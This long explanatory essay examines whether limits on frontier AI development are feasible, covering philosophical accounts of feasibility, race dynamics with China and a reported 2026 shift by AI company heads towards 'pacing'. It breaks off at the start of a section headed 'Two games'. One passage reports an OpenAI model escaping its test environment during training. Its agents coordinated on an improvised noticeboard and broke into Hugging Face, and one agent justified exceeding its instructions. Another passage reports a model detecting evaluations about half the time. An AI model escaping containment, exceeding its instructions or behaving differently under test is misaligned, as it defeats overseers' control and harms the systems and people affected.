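# Feasibility arguments against limits on advanced AI development

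## What does it mean to call a limit on AI development infeasible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China, and several say they are aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. People worry about cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and humans losing control of the systems. Researchers, politicians and, more recently, some of the developers have therefore proposed limits on the work, ranging from a duty to publish a safety document to a worldwide ban.

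Opponents of limits on advanced AI development sometimes argue that the limits would do harm. Very often, though, they argue that the limits are unrealistic because governments will never agree, companies will never comply, or China will never stop. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to ask whether a limit would be good. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical work on feasibility, Nicholas Southwood calls such judgements "deliberative agenda-setters" because people stop considering a proposal once they judge it infeasible. So it matters a lot what people mean by "infeasible", and they use the word to mean several things.

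### From safety documents to a worldwide ban

The mildest measures are transparency laws, which California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed, all with the support of the AI company Anthropic. Its head, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that under this approach developers disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report serious incidents. Developers that do so remain largely free to build and release what they like.

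Mandatory testing goes further. Under the scheme Amodei now favours, any model above a set amount of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform) would have to be tested by an outside evaluator. The evaluator would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block the model's release. Amodei bases the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Licensing is similar, but a developer may not proceed at all until an authority gives permission.

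Restraint is the general word for anything that holds back the technology itself. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI's gains in capability without stopping them. Amodei also called for pacing in September 2026, as Homeland Security Newswire reported in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models, with a condition or date for resuming. A halt is an open-ended prohibition.

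Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants nobody to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low, since by their figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban some kinds of AI research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with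 less compute. The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the treaty, possibly for decades.

These measures differ in severity and also in how many actors must take part. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in his own name, separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone, such as spending a lead over rivals on safety work, from restraint that requires several actors. A single company could stop training tomorrow, while even a mild reporting rule that bound every country would take years of diplomacy. Much of the difficulty of the strongest measures probably comes from the number of parties that must agree and the difficulty of monitoring them, more than from the strictness of the rules.

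### What "unrealistic" can mean

The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a column from the Financial Times, is a good specimen of the ordinary usage. The columnist thinks that the world should certainly try to regulate AI, and also that the attempt will probably fail. Fail how, though? Perhaps Washington and Beijing never sit down. Perhaps they sign something and cheat, or keep their word and find that the danger came from somewhere else. Each of these is a different forecast, and different evidence would change it. At least five claims go under the one word:

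- The measure is technically impossible. If no method existed for detecting a secret training run, say, a treaty that depended on detection could not work however much everyone wanted it to. This is mostly a matter for engineers.
- It would fail if tried. The tools exist, and governments make a real effort, but the negotiations collapse or the rules miss their target.
- It would not last. The measure works for a while, and then algorithms improve, or chips spread, or a new government walks away.
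- Nobody will try. This is a prediction about motives. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire, and a forecaster would be foolish to ignore that.
- It costs too much, in delayed medicines or lost revenue or military disadvantage.

People can accept some of these claims and deny others. Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they write that the political will for it (the readiness of governments and publics to accept its burdens) does not yet exist. A critic who says that illegal training runs would escape the inspectors is disputing the treaty's technical sufficiency, while one who says that no government would sign is repeating a point from the paper's abstract.

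Some philosophers have defined the feasible as whatever people can achieve without undue cost, but Southwood gives a good reason to resist this definition. An infeasible proposal is no longer an option, but a very costly one still is, because every alternative may be more costly. He also reports finding, with Matthew Lindauer, that people hesitate to call a seriously costly proposal feasible but stop hesitating once someone states the costs openly. They seem to have been using "infeasible" to say that the proposal was costly because they had no other way to say so.

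Two other confusions on Southwood's list are very common in politics. People call a proposal infeasible because they think it is wrong, or because they have replaced it with a harder one without saying so. For example, they call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they mean a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. Similarly, someone might dismiss a pause on AI development as infeasible while picturing a pause that requires no sacrifice from developers.

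### Would it succeed if they tried?

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from a rough definition of a feasible state of affairs as one we could actually bring about. "Could" here doesn't mean "probably will". Australia could invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific state, though it is virtually certain not to. For that reason, Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed a conditional test in 2007, under which something is feasible for a person or group if they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that test, it is feasible for the Australian government to process refugees on its own soil, even though it is strongly disposed not to try. Eliminating recreational drugs is infeasible because the government would be unlikely to succeed even if it tried.

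Holly Lawford-Smith gives the fullest version in *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2012), where she divides obstacles into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints rule an outcome out, and include logic, the laws of nature, and temporary limits such as the absolute size of a budget or workforce. Economic systems, institutions, culture, and what other people are willing to do are soft constraints, which only make an outcome less likely. An outcome is feasible in a yes-or-no sense if no hard constraint rules it out, meaning that some available action gives it a probability above zero. She thinks this sense is nearly useless in politics because it excludes almost nothing, and prefers to ask how feasible an outcome is. She expresses this as P(O | A*), the probability of the outcome O given A*, the most promising action open to the agent in question.

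The feasibility of a limit on AI includes its durability, because people want a limit that holds for some period, and an action that produces one for only two weeks has not achieved that. The effort required, however, does not make a limit less feasible. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could save his marriage only by staging his wife's favourite opera, which would take all his time and money. He can do it, though it would be very hard. Trying to double your money at roulette, by contrast, takes no effort but fails more than half the time. So knowing that a treaty would need a huge diplomatic push is not enough to tell whether the push would succeed.

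The answer also depends on whose effort the test assumes. Lawford-Smith doesn't count an agent's own unwillingness as a constraint, so that people can't use it as a moral excuse, but she counts everyone else's as a soft constraint. In her example, Kim Jong-un could easily lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration, but Australia can do little to take in North Koreans because that depends on Kim. Similarly, Chinese reluctance makes an AI treaty less feasible for the United States, but American reluctance does not. An American official who calls the treaty infeasible because America would never sign is describing a decision by the United States rather than a constraint on it.

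However, this account also gives sceptics of restraint real support. Lawford-Smith denies that global carbon neutrality is feasible merely because every country could do its share. Nobody can decide for all of them, and she thinks an account of feasibility that ignored collective action problems would be far too generous. A worldwide halt to AI development raises the same problem, though the judgement about a halt's feasibility may be quite different if one assumes that the American and Chinese governments are trying together. Southwood concedes that philosophers have no settled theory for groups that do not yet act as a unit, whose members may each be able to do their part but unable to work together. It is therefore sensible to specify every time who is assumed to be trying. An AI policy measure is then feasible if those people could bring it about and keep it up if they seriously tried.

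A known weakness of the conditional test is that it ignores whether someone is able to try. Southwood supposes that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water where someone is drowning. The test counts the rescue as feasible because he would succeed if he tried, but to many people that seems wrong. Great powers in a race might likewise be too frightened of each other to be capable of trying to limit AI development. Showing this would take an argument about incapacity, because a long record of not trying could also be explained by unwillingness.

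### Unwilling and unable

David Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2014) distinguishes being unwilling to do something from being unable to do it. Estlund is very unlikely to dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he could easily do it. The dance doesn't get harder as it gets less likely, so improbability isn't a kind of difficulty. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that people are only obliged to do what they are able to do. He denies that they are only obliged to do what they are reasonably likely to do, because it would be strange for a duty to lapse whenever people were disposed to ignore it.

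He adds that people may be able to do something even when nobody can make them do it. A parent may be unable to get a teenage son to school on time because the boy will linger at the mirror whatever anyone says, but the boy could still arrive on time. Likewise, nobody can get every official in a country to stop hiring relatives, although every official could stop. The same distinction applies to treaties. A campaigner who says it is impossible to make two presidents sign an agreement may be right about the campaigner's own powers, but it does not follow that the presidents are unable to sign.

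The natural reply is that people who want to reduce a danger have to act in the world as it will be. An organisation with ten staff and a year's funding cannot spend it on policies that governments ought to adopt but won't. Brian Carey (2025) accommodates this point in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, arguing that feasibility claims have several uses, including predicting, ranking options and allocating blame, and that it matters morally whether people use limited resources well. Michael Frazer answers Estlund more sharply in *Utopophobia as a Vocation*, remarking that some activities far more valuable than fiddling are still impermissible while Rome burns. Jiawei Zhang (2025) makes a related criticism of AI governance proposals. Borrowing from the economist Harold Demsetz, he argues that they measure the real world against an ideal one and commit the fallacy that "people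 could be different".

Estlund concedes that the likelihood of success is a proper test for practical goals, and that pursuing what will never happen can be wasteful or even disastrous. He illustrates this with Professor Procrastinate, a character he takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to accept a manuscript for review and to review it, but he knows that if he accepts he will not finish. He had therefore better decline, though he remains at fault for being someone who won't finish. Duties can come in packages, and fulfilling only part of a package may be worse than fulfilling none of it. A surgeon, for example, should not make an incision that nobody will sew up. For AI, the corresponding worry is a limit that careful parties keep and careless ones ignore. Two countries might be obliged to slow down together, but it might still be a mistake for one to slow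 down when the other is certain not to.

So both sides are right, but about different questions. People's unwillingness to adopt a measure does not show that it is beyond anyone's power, but it does show that a campaigner might waste a year on it. It also matters who is speaking. Southwood notes that a journal editor may sensibly decide against sending Professor Procrastinate a paper because he won't finish it, but the same reasoning sounds wrong coming from Procrastinate himself. Similarly, the head of an AI company who says that no AI company will slow down is partly forecasting his own conduct, unlike a think tank analyst who says the same thing.

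### Futility, perversity, jeopardy

Objections to the feasibility of restraint also get mixed up with other kinds of objection, and an older scheme helps to separate them. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found the same three arguments recurring in attacks on civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state. The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing beneath the surface. The perversity thesis is that it will produce the exact opposite of what the reformers want. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger an earlier, more precious achievement.

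All three kinds of argument are used against limits on AI. The claim that if one country stops, another will produce the same models is a futility argument. Carlsmith, who on balance wants the ability to restrain AI, lists several dangers of the perverse kind. Clumsy restraint could provoke a backlash without improving safety. It could also create an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the restraint and then reaches a society that has had no time to adapt. He also worries about jeopardy, because international restraint tends to concentrate power and may cede ground to authoritarian states. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a market version of this argument, saying that pacing would enrich established companies such as Anthropic and shut out newcomers with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

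Only the futility argument is a claim about feasibility. A critic who predicts a perverse effect accepts that governments can adopt the measure and that it will change things, though in the wrong direction. A critic who argues jeopardy accepts even more. In Hirschman's description, this critic admits that the change is "feasible and even desirable" taken by itself, but objects to the harm it would do elsewhere. If the goal is fewer catastrophes and a pause is only the means, then a pause that makes catastrophe likelier has failed. In that case, a perversity argument is a reason to doubt that the pause would succeed, though it doesn't show that the pause cannot happen.

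Hirschman observed that futility and perversity arguments are hard to combine, because a measure can hardly have both no effect and a terrible one, so different critics usually make them. A similar tension appears in debates about AI, where the same speaker may say that an American pause would change nothing and that it would hand the future to China. Both claims can be true if the first is about the world's rate of progress and the second is about America's place in it, but then the second is a jeopardy argument and needs its own evidence. These arguments aren't necessarily false, since reforms do sometimes backfire. Hirschman said that groups of any political colour use them when out of power, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) likewise finds them on both the left and the right.

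### How a 3% chance can contain a 50% chance

The chance that a measure comes into force and works is a product of three factors, provided that nobody adopts it without a serious effort:

P(adopted and works) = P(serious effort) × P(adoption, given effort) × P(effectiveness, given adoption)

"Works" here includes lasting as long as it needs to. The numbers below are invented, and the two measures are only labels.

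| | Treaty | Voluntary pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious effort | 6% | 60% |
| Chance of adoption, given effort | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that it works, given adoption | 3 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of success, given effort | 50% | 5% |
| Overall chance | 3% | 3% |

The treaty and the pledge each have a 3% chance overall, so it is fair to call both unlikely. But they differ on the conditional test. Given a serious effort, the treaty would succeed about half the time, while the pledge would nearly always fail. The treaty is unlikely because few people are willing to try it, whereas plenty are willing to try the pledge but it rarely works. If a campaign raised the chance of serious effort by ten percentage points in each case, the treaty's overall chance would go from 3% to 8%, and the pledge's from 3% to 3.5%. Predictable unwillingness therefore matters a great deal to anyone choosing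 where to work, but, as in the reply to Estlund, it affects only the first factor, the chance of serious effort, and not the other two. The calculation also leaves out a measure's drawbacks, so one with excellent odds may still be a bad idea.

The method is easy to abuse. A sceptic can push any combined probability towards zero by splitting the story into more stages, unless each stage is given the higher probability it has once the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a government that has already spent two years on a negotiation and staked much of its credibility on it is more likely to ratify the result than it would be otherwise.

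The 50% also needs care because governments tend to make serious efforts after a disaster or when a deal already looks close. Success is more likely in those circumstances anyway, so the success rate in cases where governments try can differ from the chance of success if they were persuaded to try now. Lawford-Smith mentions in a footnote that decision theorists have run into trouble with conditional probabilities and turned to counterfactuals instead, and that accounts of feasibility might need the same change. A campaigner who persuaded two governments to try next spring, with no recent disaster and no deal in sight, should expect a chance of success below 50%.

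## How did slowing AI move from a dismissed idea to the stated aim of AI company heads?

In 2022, slowing AI down was close to a taboo subject, even among people who thought the technology might kill everyone. They mostly worked on making advanced AI safe and assumed that somebody would build it. Delay looked hopeless because there were several developers in more than one country, and suggesting it risked offending companies whose cooperation safety researchers wanted. That December, the researcher Katja Grace published an essay arguing that her colleagues, who already shared her fears, should think about slowing AI.

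By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly favoured some kind of restraint. The restraint they endorsed was milder than the proposals people had dismissed in 2022 and 2023, and the man who set it out in most detail still calls a pause infeasible.

### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought the idea to public attention with an open letter in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than a thousand people signed within days, including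 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month.

No leading lab announced a pause, and critics questioned whether one was feasible. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning group, saw no realistic way to hold back every team unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be terrible policy. Bill Gates said he didn't understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI, which had the best model, was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

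Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls a different objection, that developers would have wasted the extra time a pause gave them. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment (whether an AI's behaviour matches what its developers intend) was, he writes, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection was bound to lapse once the models became worth studying. It was also incomplete, because inspection methods and international agreements take years to work out however weak the current models are. Amodei himself now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing.

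### A call for prohibition

In October 2025, the institute made a much stronger demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed again, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

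The feasibility objection had changed a little by then. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published the following month may have other flaws, but it isn't vague.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he took the dangers of AI very seriously but still rejected slowing down. He wrote that the last few years should have made clear that stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and raw computation, so a company that holds back only lets others catch up. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law,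 authoritarian countries would keep going. The technology has too much economic and military value to them, and he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop without a meaningful enforcement mechanism.

In the terms of the previous section, Amodei was predicting that a slowdown would fail if tried. The simplicity of the formula is weak support for this, since the raw computation comes from chips that very few companies can make. Amodei relied on that fact himself when he described, in the same essay, a way to a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. The lack of an enforcement mechanism is a better argument, but that was the situation in January 2026, and people can build mechanisms. He also made one exception to his general doubts about international cooperation,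 seeing some chance of agreement on biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them.

### Spring and summer 2026

In April Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. The Trump administration responded by setting up voluntary reviews of new models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that when Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic had to disable both. This did not help with China, but it showed that Washington could stop an American company when it wanted to, even under an administration that disliked regulating AI.

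In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems designing and building their own successors. The company now wrote that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing, provided that the parties could verify it. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as an extremely complex form of arms control. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, had called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse. Anthropic's June position is compatible with what Amodei wrote in January, since a person can think that enforcement doesn't exist and that it would be good if it did. But Amodei had treated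 the missing mechanism as a reason to drop the subject, and by June Anthropic was treating it as something to build.

At the end of July, employees of the AI companies took up that item in a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports 1,386 signatures, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs. Amodei was among the signers, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace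 the rate of AI development".

The signers wanted the ability to slow AI down but had not yet asked anyone to do so, a more modest request than the press coverage suggested. Work on that ability was at an early stage. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for slowing AI within the United States alone. They had spent most of a week on it and said that none of the ideas was polished.

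Also in July, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, the largest online store of AI models. The model had escaped its test environment while OpenAI was training it for cybersecurity work. According to CzechCrunch, its agents (copies of the model working without constant supervision) set up an improvised noticeboard to coordinate, got in through nine software vulnerabilities and carried out about 17,600 operations. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. One agent wrote on the noticeboard that it had gone beyond its instructions, but that the task was impossible otherwise and the others were doing it too.

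The break-in may not have caused the petition, because it is unclear which came first. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September, one speaker starts the story with the break-in and another puts the petition first. The petition was also about automated AI research rather than hacking. The break-in did more to change opinion later, as its scale came out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its investigation on 26 August. By then, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in the same discussion, public anger about data centres had begun to merge with fear of agents that nobody controls, and the left had started to trust AI safety researchers, whom it used to regard as part of Silicon Valley.

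In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei's next essay came out four days later.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in worried him. He thought a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked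 computers.

He proposed three steps, which could overlap.

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment during training as well as afterwards. CzechCrunch adds that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
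2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One idea was a set of checkpoints. Once a model could escape ordinary containment, for example, its developer would need certification before going further. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government to sponsor the talks and grant an exemption.
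3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

For the third step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements from most to least achievable. The easiest would ban particular uses of AI, such as help with making biological weapons. The next would require testing each side's powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment dangers before release. A harder agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. A full pause came last, and he thought it unlikely in the foreseeable future. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says this is because compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

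The ranking depends on how much each side must give up and how much it must let the other see. A state gives up nothing it wants by promising not to help terrorists, but if it accepts a speed limit, it has to trust that its rival isn't secretly exceeding the limit.

Support came within hours, but it took different forms. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and favoured having competitors review one another's models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". Hassabis also linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body. Nobody named a rate of progress that would be slow enough.

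### January and September compared

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier AI | "Fundamentally untenable" if substantial; a "slight moderation" is possible | Necessary; an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
| Joint slowdown by democratic countries | Authoritarian countries would simply keep going | Companies should coordinate, with government support |
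| Enforcement | No meaningful mechanism exists | Evaluators inside companies; checking other countries remains hard |
| Agreement with China | Some chance on biological weapons, little elsewhere | Worth attempting, starting with the easiest agreements |
| Lead over China | Build it with chip controls and spend it on caution | The same, with tighter controls and no slowdown larger than the lead |
| Full pause | Untenable | Unlikely in the foreseeable future |

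Amodei withdrew the claim that a substantial slowdown is untenable. Pacing can reasonably be called a substantial slowdown, even though he says that progress will still seem fast. He hoped for an extra year or two, which is a long time given that he then thought six to twelve months might be enough to make a swarm of agents a danger to the whole internet.

Amodei kept almost everything he had said about China. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that under the plan, the democracies may slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warns that if they slow by more, China could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and become able to dominate the democracies militarily. He therefore wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, in which a company trains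 a cheap model on the outputs of a better one.

This rule leaves the plan short of time. In November Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, but the slowdown he hoped for in September was a year or two. Using up the entire lead would allow half of that, or one year at best. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down as well. This explains his seemingly contradictory request that the United States slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The Indian Express reports his argument that a growing American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. But he expected the danger within one year, so the plan may create that room too late.

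Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and both are about danger. Neither makes it easier to detect a secret training run in another country, but they do make doing nothing look worse. They may also make governments more willing to act, which affects the chance of a serious effort. So a good part of the move from "untenable" to "must" came from a new estimate of how harmful failure would be. The embedded evaluators were his main new contribution on feasibility, and at first they would work only inside companies that let them in.

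### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that he also said the dangers "won't happen". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, and a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

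Trump refused to try, but he did not argue that trying would fail. His refusal still mattered because two of Amodei's three steps depend on the American government. The second step ran into legal trouble almost at once. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption. But the subscribers were suing over public statements, and an actual agreement on the pace of research would presumably be more vulnerable to a lawsuit. The companies cannot remove this obstacle themselves, but Congress can, so the law is hardly a constraint on the United States.

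The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, during a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to the embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord endorsed a version of the first step, although the administration had earlier called the fear a hoax.

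### What the companies had done by December

In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and measures to pace frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve the next generation. He also restated his view that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason concerns feasibility, and even that is mainly a fear about what would follow if the democracies stopped and others did not. He doesn't say whether he would want a pause that China verifiably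 joined.

Anthropic had taken some steps by then without waiting for a law. Embedded evaluators had started work, though *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the labs are giving them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the same day that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security against theft of the model, and that no incident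 had prompted the decision.

Outsiders cannot check the original date. Still, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. So the delay was probably real. It did not affect the company's products, and new models reached customers in late September and early November.

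OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, partly because the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.

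These episodes refute the simplest version of the January claim, that no company in the race can ever wait, but they are weak evidence that companies can wait long enough to matter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland suspects the true figure is a little higher. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. The model's uncertainty is wide, but its estimates would have to be many times too low for the voluntary measures to add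 up to the year or two that Amodei wanted.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it doesn't gain much time. No one had settled how much time pacing should gain, or by what means. In mid-November, Leicht (2026), who expects governments to attempt pacing sooner or later, complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what it meant in practice.

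## Would rivals carry on if one country slowed down?

Opponents of any form of pacing argue that if the United States slows down, China will keep building frontier AI and take the lead. They say the world would then get the same dangerous technology from a worse source. President Trump used this argument when he rejected a slowdown in September, and Amodei still uses it when he rules out a pause.

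### Why each side might have to race

Suppose the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military and economic advantage over everyone else. If its rival is racing, a country that slows down loses the contest and still faces the danger it feared, now from laboratories that it doesn't control and that may be less careful. Anthropic adds that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, so the loser also gives up its influence over those rules. If the rival is not racing, a country that races can gain a lasting lead. Racing therefore looks like the right choice whatever the rival does. Two sensible, well-meaning countries may both race even though they see that they would be better off if neither did.

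People reason this way in China too. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post that went viral in September by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for the AI company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own work within a year, but he saw no point in slacking off or sabotaging a training run, since other companies' models would still develop. He also compared leaving the most advanced AI to Anthropic with letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

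Liu is probably right that his own absence would change nothing, but the same doesn't follow for a country. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of cooperation. If the United States slowed down, the world's frontier would very likely advance more slowly for a while, even if China never paused. American security agencies also accused Chinese developers in September of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. To the extent that Chinese companies keep up in this way, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake. It is therefore too strong to claim that an American slowdown would make no difference, though it is much harder to dispute that China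 would gain ground on the United States.

How much ground a country would lose depends on how long it slows down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters in September that the United States leads by at least a year, maybe a year and a half. Even on Amodei's lower estimate, the United States could slow down somewhat and still be first. A bigger lead makes a short slowdown safer, though Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

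Many measures that people attack with this argument would hardly slow anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that what safety campaigners would probably ask for after the current bills, outside safety audits and location checks for chips, would cost perhaps another 1%. It also points out that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. Pause AI, which it calls the most extreme organisation of this kind, asks primarily for an international treaty that China would have to sign. A critic who answers Pause AI by imagining America stopping alone is criticising a different proposal, which is one of the confusions on Southwood's list.

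The argument applies to an American slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead, and to a treaty if China would rather race than comply with it. Whether China would prefer to race depends on its incentives, which a little game theory helps explain.

### Two games

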